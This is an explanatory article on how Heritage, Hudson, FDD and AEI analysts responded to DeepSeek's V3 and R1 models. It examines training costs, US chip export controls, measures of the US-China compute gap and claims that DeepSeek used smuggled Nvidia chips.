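# How Conservative Think Tanks Responded to DeepSeek R1 and the Case for Tighter Chip Controls

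## DeepSeek's models, the chip rules of the time and the four think tanks

The hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, in 2023. Its V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, came close to the best American models at a reported training cost of under $6 million, and they set off an argument in Washington over US export controls. Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Analysts at the Heritage Foundation, the Hudson Institute, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), all right-of-centre think tanks, disagreed over whether DeepSeek's success meant that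 these controls had failed.

### The company and its two models

DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer Capital Management, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. DeepSeek was little known in the West but well equipped, largely because of its parent company. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and spent about $180 million on two data centres, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Only four other companies in China owned that many A100s, all of them big technology firms.

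V3 is a large language model, the kind of system behind ordinary chatbots. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, because the network consists of many small "experts" and sends each token through a few of them. This saves a great deal of compute (computing power). On general-knowledge and coding tests, V3 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it trailed both in recalling facts in English. DeepSeek put the model online for anyone to download.

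R1 followed on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. It is a reasoning model. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it generates a long stretch of working before it answers, in which it can try an approach, check it and start again. OpenAI's o1 had brought the method to public attention in 2024.

DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3's base model. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the core of the training, which used problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer can check. For each problem the model made 16 attempts. Each attempt earned a reward *r*, mostly for a correct final answer, and the software then compared it with the rest of its group:

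advantage = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes outputs like the right attempts more likely and outputs like the wrong ones less likely. A model can learn to reason this way without human-written examples. A trial version called R1-Zero did so, and its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer during training, but it also mixed English and Chinese in ways that made it hard to read. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

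The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, a mathematics exam, against 79.2% for o1 and 39.2% for V3. It trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and on a test of factual recall (30.1% to 47.0%). DeepSeek took its o1 figures from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. It is fair to describe R1 as close to the best American models, and strongest in mathematics and competitive programming.

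Reasoning models use extra compute to work through each question a user asks. They therefore made inference (running a finished model to answer users) more important relative to training (building the model from data), and different chips suit the two jobs.

### What the $5.6 million covers

The famous cost figure is for V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the hours its Nvidia H800 chips spent on the training run by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

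| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3 pre-training (the main run) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3 extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1, added on top of V3 | 147,000 | $0.294 million |

DeepSeek ran the job on 2,048 chips. At that scale, 2,788,000 chip-hours is about 57 days, which fits the company's statement that the main run took less than two months. The R1 figure comes from a later revision of *DeepSeek-R1*, so commentators in January 2025 did not have it. Including it brings the combined cost of the two models to about $5.9 million.

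The $5.576 million figure is based on a notional rent of $2 per GPU-hour for chips in DeepSeek's own cluster, and it leaves out the purchase of the chips and staff wages. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that it also excludes earlier research and trial runs. CSIS mistakenly adds post-training to the omissions, but DeepSeek's own table includes 5,000 GPU-hours for it. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times as much. That estimate rests on anonymous sources and covers the whole fleet, including whatever the hedge fund used for trading, so it doesn't refute the smaller figure, which covers a single successful run. Much of the later quarrel over what DeepSeek proved about the controls came from people comparing the cost of that one run with what American companies had spent to be able to attempt such runs.

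### The chip rules, October 2022 to January 2025

During Trump's first term, BIS restricted exports mainly by blacklisting individual Chinese firms such as Huawei. The Biden administration added limits on the technology itself, in four main steps before R1's release.

In October 2022, BIS restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. This caught the A100, then Nvidia's best chip on the market, and the H100 that was about to replace it. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design something new for China. But Nvidia chips contain tiny fuses that let the company switch off faulty parts after manufacture, and Nvidia blew some of them on the A100 to slow its links without reducing its processing power. The resulting chip, the A800, was legal to sell to China. Nvidia also lightly redesigned the H100 to make the H800. Former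 officials told CSIS that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023. In the year between the original rules and that response, Nvidia's sales to China passed $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips.

In October 2023, BIS changed the test to total processing performance and performance density (processing power per unit of chip area), which barred the A800 and H800. Nvidia then made the H20, which had much less processing power but fast memory.

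In December 2024, BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. It also tightened the rules on chip-making machines and blacklisted 140 more Chinese entities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). News of the memory plan had leaked in July, which left China five months to stockpile. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) pointed out that the rules also left an odd gap, because a Chinese company could no longer buy the memory by itself but could still buy an H20 chip with the memory inside.

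On 15 January 2025, five days before R1, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 partner countries could get advanced chips without a licence. Most other countries faced caps on total computing power, and BIS would by default deny licences for China, Russia and North Korea. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through third countries, including by remote access (renting computing power on chips in a data centre abroad). The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

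The figures below for four Nvidia chips come from Nvidia's data sheets, except the H20's, which come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*.

| Chip | Legal to sell to China without a licence | Processing speed (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | Until the 2022 rules | 312 | 2.0 |
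| H100 | Never | 989 | 3.35 |
| H800 | From the 2022 rules until October 2023 | 989 | 3.35 |
| H20 | From the 2023 rules; still legal when R1 appeared | 148 | 4.0 |

Training speed usually depends on a chip's processing speed. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, explains that memory bandwidth is usually the limit for inference. The H20 is poor for training because its processing speed is 6.7 times lower than the H100's and about half that of the A100 of 2020. Going by processing speed alone, a training run like V3's would have needed roughly 13,700 H20s to finish in the same two months. But the H20 has about a fifth more memory bandwidth than the H100, so it was a good chip for serving R1 to users, and China could buy it freely.

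The H800 equals the H100 in both columns, but its links to other chips were slower, which matters when thousands of chips work on one model. DeepSeek's engineers found that their chips were spending about as much time exchanging data as calculating, so they wrote software that did both at once and hid most of the delay. If the company's account of its hardware is right (some analysts doubt it), V3 ran on chips that had been legal to buy until fourteen months before its release.

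### The market fall of 27 January 2025

By Monday 27 January DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% that day, then the largest one-day loss of market value for any company. Most press reports put the loss at a little under $600 billion, and CSIS puts it at a little over. The Nasdaq Composite fell about 3%. Investors feared that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed fewer of them.

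The timing of the sell-off is a little strange, since the $5.576 million figure had been public for a month. But in January R1 matched o1 in mathematics, and millions of people installed the app. Nvidia's shares had recovered most of the loss by March, but by then DeepSeek had become a political issue.

### The think tanks and their analysts

The **Heritage Foundation** is a conservative policy institute with close ties to the Trump movement, best known recently for Project 2025, its plan for a second Trump term. Daniel Cochrane works there on technology policy, and Bryan Burack and Jeff Smith work on China and Asia.

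The **Hudson Institute**, which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn co-founded in 1961, focuses on defence and foreign policy and takes a hard line on Beijing. Nury Turkel, a lawyer and former senior fellow, wrote its report on export controls and DeepSeek. Thomas Duesterberg writes on trade and manufacturing. David Feith, a former State Department official, served on Trump's National Security Council staff in early 2025.

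**FDD** was founded in 2001 and became known for its work on terrorism and Iran before it built up a China programme. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, chairs that programme. Its staff include Craig Singleton, a senior fellow and former diplomat, and Jack Burnham, a research analyst.

**AEI** is the oldest of the four and the most attached to free markets. It takes no institutional positions, so its scholars speak only for themselves. Will Rinehart studies technology and regulation, and Klon Kitchen studies technology and national security. Chris Miller wrote *Chip War*, a widely read history of the semiconductor industry.

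Pottinger and Dario Amodei published a piece on chip controls two weeks before R1 was released. They did not mention DeepSeek, although V3 was already out, and none of the early pieces below is a response to V3 alone. Heritage has no entry because dates are missing for its comments, so its absence is not evidence that its analysts were silent.

- **6 January 2025.** Amodei and Pottinger (2025), in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, argued that the controls appeared to be working and called for a crackdown on shell companies that set up data centres for China in third countries. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek.
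- **27 January.** Rinehart (2025), in *AI's Emerging Paradox*, wrote that DeepSeek had kept up with the leaders despite the controls, and that this challenged the belief that frontier AI needs computing resources only rich Western companies have.
- **30 January.** FDD's *'AI's Sputnik Moment'* (2025) took its title from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's description of R1. It was careful about the facts, with a "reportedly" for R1's performance and an "allegedly" for its low cost.
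- **By 19 April.** Duesterberg had written on DeepSeek and trade policy in the *Wall Street Journal*. The Hudson Institute's *Trade Policies to Counter China's Tech Challenge* (2025), a newsletter promoting the article, mentioned allegations that DeepSeek had relied on illicitly acquired data.

Turkel's *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, also written after R1, opens with Trump's description of DeepSeek as a "wake-up call" for American technology companies.

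Amodei and Pottinger cited the unnamed head of a leading Chinese AI firm, who had called the embargo on high-end chips his main obstacle, as evidence that the controls were working. He was very probably Liang Wenfeng, who had told an interviewer in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but bans on shipments of advanced chips. Three weeks after the article appeared, others were citing DeepSeek as proof that the controls had failed.

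## Did the chip controls fail or work?

People who said in early 2025 that the chip controls were working, or had failed, were often applying different standards. At least three were in use:

- Denial: China gets no advanced chips. Kitchen (2025), in *Deepseek's AI Breakthroughs Don't Change the Fundamentals*, came closest to this, writing that the controls had "effectively cut Beijing off" from the best ones.
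- Delay: China's progress is slower and dearer than it would otherwise be. Rinehart had this in mind when he wrote that he had become less certain the controls could slow Chinese AI. So did Burack and Rohlman (2025), in *President Trump Is Protecting America's Technological Edge Over China*, who measured success by how many years Chinese chipmakers trail.
- Compute lead: the United States keeps far more total computing power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) used this standard. Miller of AEI and Feith of Hudson did so later.

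If a smuggler gets 5,000 banned chips into China, denial has failed, but an American lead of several million chips is barely smaller.

### The argument that the controls failed

Put as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. The controls were meant to keep China away from the frontier of AI.
2. R1 is near the frontier.
3. DeepSeek built R1 under the controls.

On 27 January 2025, Rinehart came closer than any other analyst at the four think tanks to saying that the controls had failed. He accepted that Washington still decided who could buy the best chips, but worried that this power had become less useful. DeepSeek's engineers, short of hardware, had found ways to train good models with less of it, and others could now follow them. He thought Russia, Iran, Pakistan and perhaps even a billionaire with the right staff might have a route to sophisticated AI.

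John Villasenor made much the same case two days later in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published by Brookings, which is not a conservative institution. He argued that companies with plenty of chips have little reason to use them efficiently, while Chinese engineers have no choice. He expected China to make leading chips of its own eventually, giving it good hardware as well as efficient software. He recommended that the US outpace China through investment and light regulation. He made his argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate.

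Rinehart also conceded that pushing past the current frontier might still take enormous computing resources. He reported that the advanced chips of SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, cost 50% more than those of its Taiwanese rival TSMC and were of lower quality. If the controls are judged by whether they delay China, that counts in their favour.

### Kitchen's reply

Kitchen, who also writes for AEI, argued nearly the opposite in an article on 29 January. He wrote that DeepSeek had got more out of downgraded chips, but that efficient software does not replace raw computing power and hardware remains the decisive factor. He compared quoting the training cost to calling a fighter jet cheap because the last bolt costs a few dollars. He wanted stricter enforcement and more American investment in computing, chipmaking and talent.

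Despite their headlines, the two men agreed that China could not freely buy the best chips and that DeepSeek had made clever use of lesser ones. They disagreed about whether clever software can replace chips. The Foundation for American Innovation argued that software and chips are complements. If Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times farther on the same petrol, it said, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. It added that nobody thinks OpenAI or Meta would do better with 90% less computing power. And since DeepSeek published its methods, American companies could use them on much bigger clusters.

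On a rough comparison, DeepSeek's efficiency was also at the fast end of an existing trend rather than a break from it. The Foundation for American Innovation estimated that progress in algorithms was equivalent to doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, which at those rates allows a gain of about 3 to 18 times. Rinehart put the cost of GPT-4 at $80 million to $100 million and that of V3 at $5.5 million, a ratio of roughly 15 to 18, though the two costs may not cover the same things.

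Rinehart seems right about the last frontier model. Any given level of ability costs less to reach each year, so chip controls cannot keep China from matching an older American model for long. But the controls can still affect who is able to build the next frontier model and how many people can use it, so Kitchen seems right about that one.

### Testing the premises

The third premise, that DeepSeek built R1 under the controls, is the weakest. The H800s that DeepSeek says it used were legal until October 2023. Burack and Rohlman made this point in April 2025 and described the chips as designed solely to dodge the rules. The Foundation for American Innovation added that controls take time to have an effect. A new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and ship, and in January 2025 Nvidia had only just begun to deliver Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. Chinese companies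 were therefore still using hardware close to what most American companies had. The foundation expected the gap to widen as Chinese stockpiles aged.

Defending the policy this way means admitting that the 2022 rules left a loophole open for a year, and CSIS concluded that DeepSeek's success did partly reflect such early failures. The H800 shows that those rules were badly drafted, but not that good rules would be useless.

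The designers of the controls can hardly have expected to prevent China from building any good models, since the rules set performance limits and always left weaker chips on sale. In CSIS's view, controls can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts. The Foundation for American Innovation described the aim as limiting China's total resources for training AI more than stopping any single project.

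It is harder to dispute that R1 was close to the frontier. The foundation called DeepSeek "a single data point", which may be fair but doesn't contradict that claim.

The foundation also quoted Liang Wenfeng's complaint about the chip bans, as did Burack and Rohlman. He made it in July 2024, before V3 or R1 existed, so he was not making excuses for either model. The complaint is good evidence that the controls hurt DeepSeek. But the company released R1 six months later, so his complaint supports the claim that the controls slowed DeepSeek, and not that they kept it from building advanced models.

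Defenders of the controls disagreed about which chips DeepSeek had used. Kitchen described a company making do with downgraded chips. Burack and Rohlman wrote that DeepSeek's models relied on large volumes of chips near the global state of the art, some possibly smuggled. If that is right, the controls had already failed to keep such chips from DeepSeek, and Burack and Rohlman did call for tighter rules and more enforcement. Their best evidence that the controls had slowed China was a statement by the head of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, that they had left the country 10 to 15 years behind in producing high-end chips. That statement is about China's ability to make chips, and a company can train a good model on imported or rented ones.

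### The claims about timing and secret state money

FDD and Heritage analysts also argued that R1's release was meant to make the controls look like a failure. Jack Burnham wrote in FDD's 30 January brief that releasing R1 in Trump's first week "appears to be a calculated move" to rattle confidence in American AI and raise doubts about the controls. Burack and Rohlman were more certain, saying that China's tech industry had tried to intimidate Trump. They compared R1's release to Huawei's 2023 launch of a phone with a Chinese-made chip while the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China.

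The claim could be true, but there is little evidence for it. Burnham relies only on the release date. The Huawei parallel adds little, because Burack and Rohlman assume the motive there too, and Huawei is a different company. A document, a witness or a sign that DeepSeek had held back a finished model would be better evidence, but neither article contains any. The theory also fits badly with the cost figure, which DeepSeek had already published in December. The Lunar New Year holiday could also explain the timing, since it began on 28 January and a team hoping to finish before the break would have released R1 at about the same time.

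Soon after the market fall, Cochrane told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the Chinese government had "probably" subsidised DeepSeek heavily and provided much of its infrastructure behind the scenes. He presented this as a guess and cited no evidence. He reasoned that $5 million looked absurd beside the billions that American companies were spending. The figure is much less absurd given that it covers a single training run and that High-Flyer is known to have bought thousands of chips itself.

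The Foundation for American Innovation reported that China had announced a one-trillion-yuan ($139 billion) state funding plan for AI data centres in the last week of January, and the foundation expected some of the money to flow through DeepSeek. But Beijing announced the plan openly and after R1's release, so it is not evidence that R1 was secretly subsidised.

### What would count as failure?

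Kitchen wrote that DeepSeek's workarounds proved the restrictions were working. Burack and Rohlman took China's discomfort as a clear sign that the controls were effective. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) listed Chinese complaints and smuggling as signs of a policy that is "biting". Yet the same analysts would presumably also have called the controls a success if Chinese companies had quietly obeyed them, so these reactions are weak evidence that the controls worked.

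The argument still has some merit, because nobody pays a smuggler for a chip he can buy legally, so smuggling does show that the controls make chips scarcer. But the amount of smuggling matters a great deal. Feith himself cited an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, which is evidence of large-scale evasion as well as strong demand.

Three measures would be harder to explain away, provided that analysts commit to them in advance:

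- The compute gap. The controls are failing if China's total computing power catches up with America's over several years.
- The lag between models. They are failing if Chinese models trail by only a month or two, on tests that the developer did not choose.
- Chip prices in China. They are failing if controlled chips cost about the same in Shenzhen as in California. The Foundation for American Innovation predicted that lifting the controls would make prices equalise in this way.

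The lag between models is the hardest of these measures to interpret, because it depends on talent and electricity as well as chips. Miller (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee that December, judged that China leads in electrical power and is keeping more of its best researchers at home. The lag could therefore be short even if the controls work, or long for other reasons.

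### The compute gap

Miller told the senators that DeepSeek had been overhyped. He cited median estimates that in 2026 and 2027 China would have less than 5% of the West's capacity to make chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation, though its economy is about a fifth of the world's. He also listed ways the American lead could shrink, including the possibility, also raised by Rinehart, that software might make computing power matter less. To this he answered that the big technology companies in both countries were still spending heavily on computing power.

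Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations has made the most detailed comparison of Nvidia and Huawei. He explained his approach in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview: up to a point a company can link many weaker chips together, so what matters is

total compute = performance per chip × number of chips

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips that year, twice the highest public estimate. Nvidia would make about 4.5 million, and the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's. McGuire put Huawei's total computing power at about 5% of Nvidia's. This is higher than the 3.6% these numbers imply, presumably because a fifth of Nvidia's chips were from an older generation. Even on these generous assumptions, Huawei's total falls to 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's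 published plans show its 2026 chips as less powerful than its best 2025 chip, which McGuire took as a possible sign of trouble in Chinese factories.

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports a threefold gap between the leading American and Chinese chips, down from about tenfold in 2018. That is smaller than McGuire's fivefold gap, probably in part because the two used different measures of performance and different American chips. Epoch AI also looked at past chips, while McGuire looked at company plans up to 2027, so the gap may have narrowed for years and then begun to widen.

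Some of China's progress came from a failure to enforce the controls. TSMC made about three million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that they were equivalent to roughly a million H100s.

The size of the American lead depends heavily on what is counted. IFP estimated how much new computing power each country would obtain in 2026, first with no American exports or smuggling and then with sales of the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reported a researcher's estimate, given on Bloomberg television, that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China 10%.

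| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | One Nvidia B200 and one Huawei Ascend 910C | 3 times |
| McGuire | The best chip of each country | 5 times in late 2025, 17 times by late 2027 |
| McGuire | Yearly output of Nvidia and Huawei, on assumptions generous to Huawei | About 20 times in 2025, 25 in 2026, 50 in 2027 |
| IFP | New compute in 2026, no exports or smuggling | 31 times |
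| IFP | New compute in 2026, with B30A sales to China | Under 4 times |
| EconoTimes | Each country's share of world AI compute, November 2026 | About 7 times |

The sevenfold lead is much smaller than the 31-fold one because China's 10% includes chips it imported legally before the rules changed and chips it smuggled in. The sevenfold figure is probably more useful for judging what the controls have achieved so far. The two IFP rows suggest that China's computing power in the near future depends less on Huawei than on what Washington allows Nvidia to sell, which strongly supports the controls if they are judged by compute lead.

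The chip controls have failed if they are judged by whether they keep advanced chips from Chinese developers. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that Chinese developers were still training models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips, either smuggled into China or located in data centres abroad.

### The lag between models

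In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while the tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months.

CAISI treated models like students sitting an exam. It gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimated both from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

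probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then placed the models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 13 times the odds of solving a given task. The models were nearly level in mathematics, but on a private programming test GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%. CAISI is not a disinterested party, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. But it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test to check that it was running the model properly.

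R1 had matched o1 in mathematics about four months after o1's first preview. The two comparisons differ too much to show that the lag has doubled, but they don't suggest that DeepSeek has been catching up. In September 2026, DeepSeek then released V4.1-Flash, which had higher benchmark scores than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that early outside evidence suggested good performance for the price rather than a clear lead in ability.

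### The slowdown of November 2026

Several Chinese companies ran into trouble in November 2026, the month the Commerce Department introduced a rule on remote access. Tencent said that its next model would be late and that development would slow, according to EconoTimes. Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028 and planned to train its next model on Chinese chips. Z.ai had reportedly delayed a model because of the new restrictions. The prices of controlled chips had risen inside China, which could mean that fewer were getting through or that demand was rising. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also pointed to a clampdown by American AI companies on practices that Chinese developers had long relied on. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months.

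This is the best evidence so far for delay, because the companies themselves reported it and it came right after the rules changed. But it is only a few weeks old, and a delayed model may still be good. If closing off rented chips abroad did this much damage, the earlier controls were much looser than their defenders implied in January 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) describes Chinese labs as "creeping ever closer" to their American rivals before the latest restrictions.

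Scarcity may yet affect hardware in the way Villasenor and Rinehart described. Analysts quoted in *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?* (Ng, 2026) expected short-term pressure on Chinese AI companies but thought the shock could speed up China's own chip development. According to EconoTimes, Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research said that training frontier models still required the most advanced processors and that the gap could widen over the next two years. Sun thought DeepSeek might cope better than its Chinese rivals because it had concentrated on efficient design and already used Huawei chips for some of its work.

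## The claims that DeepSeek used smuggled chips and copied American models

Within days of the market fall, accusations spread that DeepSeek had trained its models on chips smuggled into China and that it had copied American models, above all OpenAI's. If either accusation is true, R1 is weaker evidence of what a Chinese company can do by itself with the hardware the rules allowed it.

### Where DeepSeek's chips could have come from

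A Chinese company could get Nvidia chips in four ways, which commentators often ran together:

- buy them before the October 2022 rules;
- buy chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the rules, while they were still legal;
- buy smuggled ones;
- rent time on chips in a data centre abroad, which was legal until November 2026.

Only smuggling breaks the rules. On 31 January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips.

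| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | How DeepSeek could have got them legally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 10,000 | Bought before October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Bought before October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Bought at any time up to R1's release |
| H100 | 10,000 | Only by renting them abroad |

About 50,000 of the 60,000 chips can be explained without smuggling. The remaining 10,000 or so, the H100s, are suspicious, though "access" to them does not necessarily mean that they were in China.

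The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported using for V3 would be a fifth of its estimated H800 stock, and the model's design is consistent with the company's account. Developers often split the arithmetic of each layer among the chips in a server. The chips must then exchange partial results at every layer, which is slow over the H800's links. DeepSeek's technical report describes how the company saved enough memory in other ways to train V3 without splitting layers this way. Its engineers also sent each token to experts on at most four servers, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores to handle communication. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to take these steps, but they don't prove that DeepSeek used H800s, because the same software would run on H100s and the connections between servers are a bottleneck for either chip.

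Some of the best support for DeepSeek's account comes from one of its critics. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, complained to the commerce secretary that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), he quoted Nvidia as crediting R1's performance to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800. If Nvidia helped DeepSeek optimize R1 for the H800, DeepSeek was presumably using that chip.

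### The smuggling claims of early 2025

Nvidia said after the market fall that DeepSeek's computing power complied with the export rules. Kitchen wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling but did not accuse DeepSeek of using smuggled chips. Burack and Rohlman went a little further in April, saying DeepSeek had "possibly" used them. That month FDD's *Probing DeepSeek's Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025), by Jack Burnham and Johanna Yang, cited as evidence a criminal case in Singapore and a report by the House China committee.

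Singaporean police had raided 22 locations and arrested at least nine people, and in late February prosecutors charged three of them with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. FDD instead described the three as arrested for violating American export controls by allegedly selling Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The link to DeepSeek came from the press. A Singaporean minister said in March that the servers might contain Nvidia chips, which does not establish that DeepSeek received them.

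The House committee's report, published on 16 April 2025, said that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently" restricted, citing the SemiAnalysis estimate. The restricted chips included A100s and H800s, which had been legal when DeepSeek could have bought them, and H20s, which the Commerce Department had restricted the day before. By SemiAnalysis's numbers, at most 10,000 of the chips had been restricted all along. FDD's summary changed this to a claim that DeepSeek had "illicitly accessed" Nvidia's chips.

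The committee also wrote to Nvidia and opened an investigation into its sales across Asia. It had noticed that Nvidia attributed a large share of its revenue to Singapore, although chips shipped there accounted for less than 2%. That is a good reason to ask where the other chips went, but it isn't evidence of smuggling by itself, since a company can pay in Singapore for servers in another country. The discrepancy also has no particular connection to DeepSeek.

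### The Blackwell evidence

The case against DeepSeek's later models is stronger. In December 2025 The Information, citing six unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes the alleged route. The chips went legally to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. Dealers then took the servers apart, got them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China. Nvidia called the scheme "farfetched" and said it had received no tips about it.

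Two months later, a senior Trump administration official made a similar claim in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), adding that the Blackwells were probably at a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove any technical signs that it had used the chips and, according to the Deccan Herald, would not say how the government got this information.

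DeepSeek did not remove all signs of which chips it used. In November 2026 Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which examined the parameters that Chinese companies had released online. Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers, using a formula and a starting number called a seed. The chip's processor cores share this work, so the pattern depends partly on how many cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves a faint trace of the originals.

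DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for any that reproduced the trace. The best match should reach about 8 sigma by luck alone, where sigma measures how far a result stands above random noise. The strongest matches for six recent Chinese models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. DeepSeek's V4-Flash matched Blackwell chips with 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched Blackwells with 152. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

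The trace is very good evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, but weaker evidence of smuggling. Unemployment Labs acknowledges that it does not show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. A rented cluster in Malaysia would leave the same trace as a smuggled cluster in Inner Mongolia. The trace also shows only which chips were used to start the model, not which ones trained it. The smuggling claim itself still comes only from unnamed sources, though they are more credible now than in February because they named the right chip before anyone had published technical evidence.

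None of this is evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 or R1 on smuggled chips. V3's parameters match the older Hopper generation, which includes both the H800 and the H100, and the method cannot distinguish between the two.

### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's testimony

The largest smuggling case so far involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rented out computing power. The published evidence is about China as a whole and does not link Megaspeed to DeepSeek.

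McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts Megaspeed's history, drawing on the *New York Times*. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a holding company owned by Megaspeed executive Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a new Singaporean entity, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Suppliers sent the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

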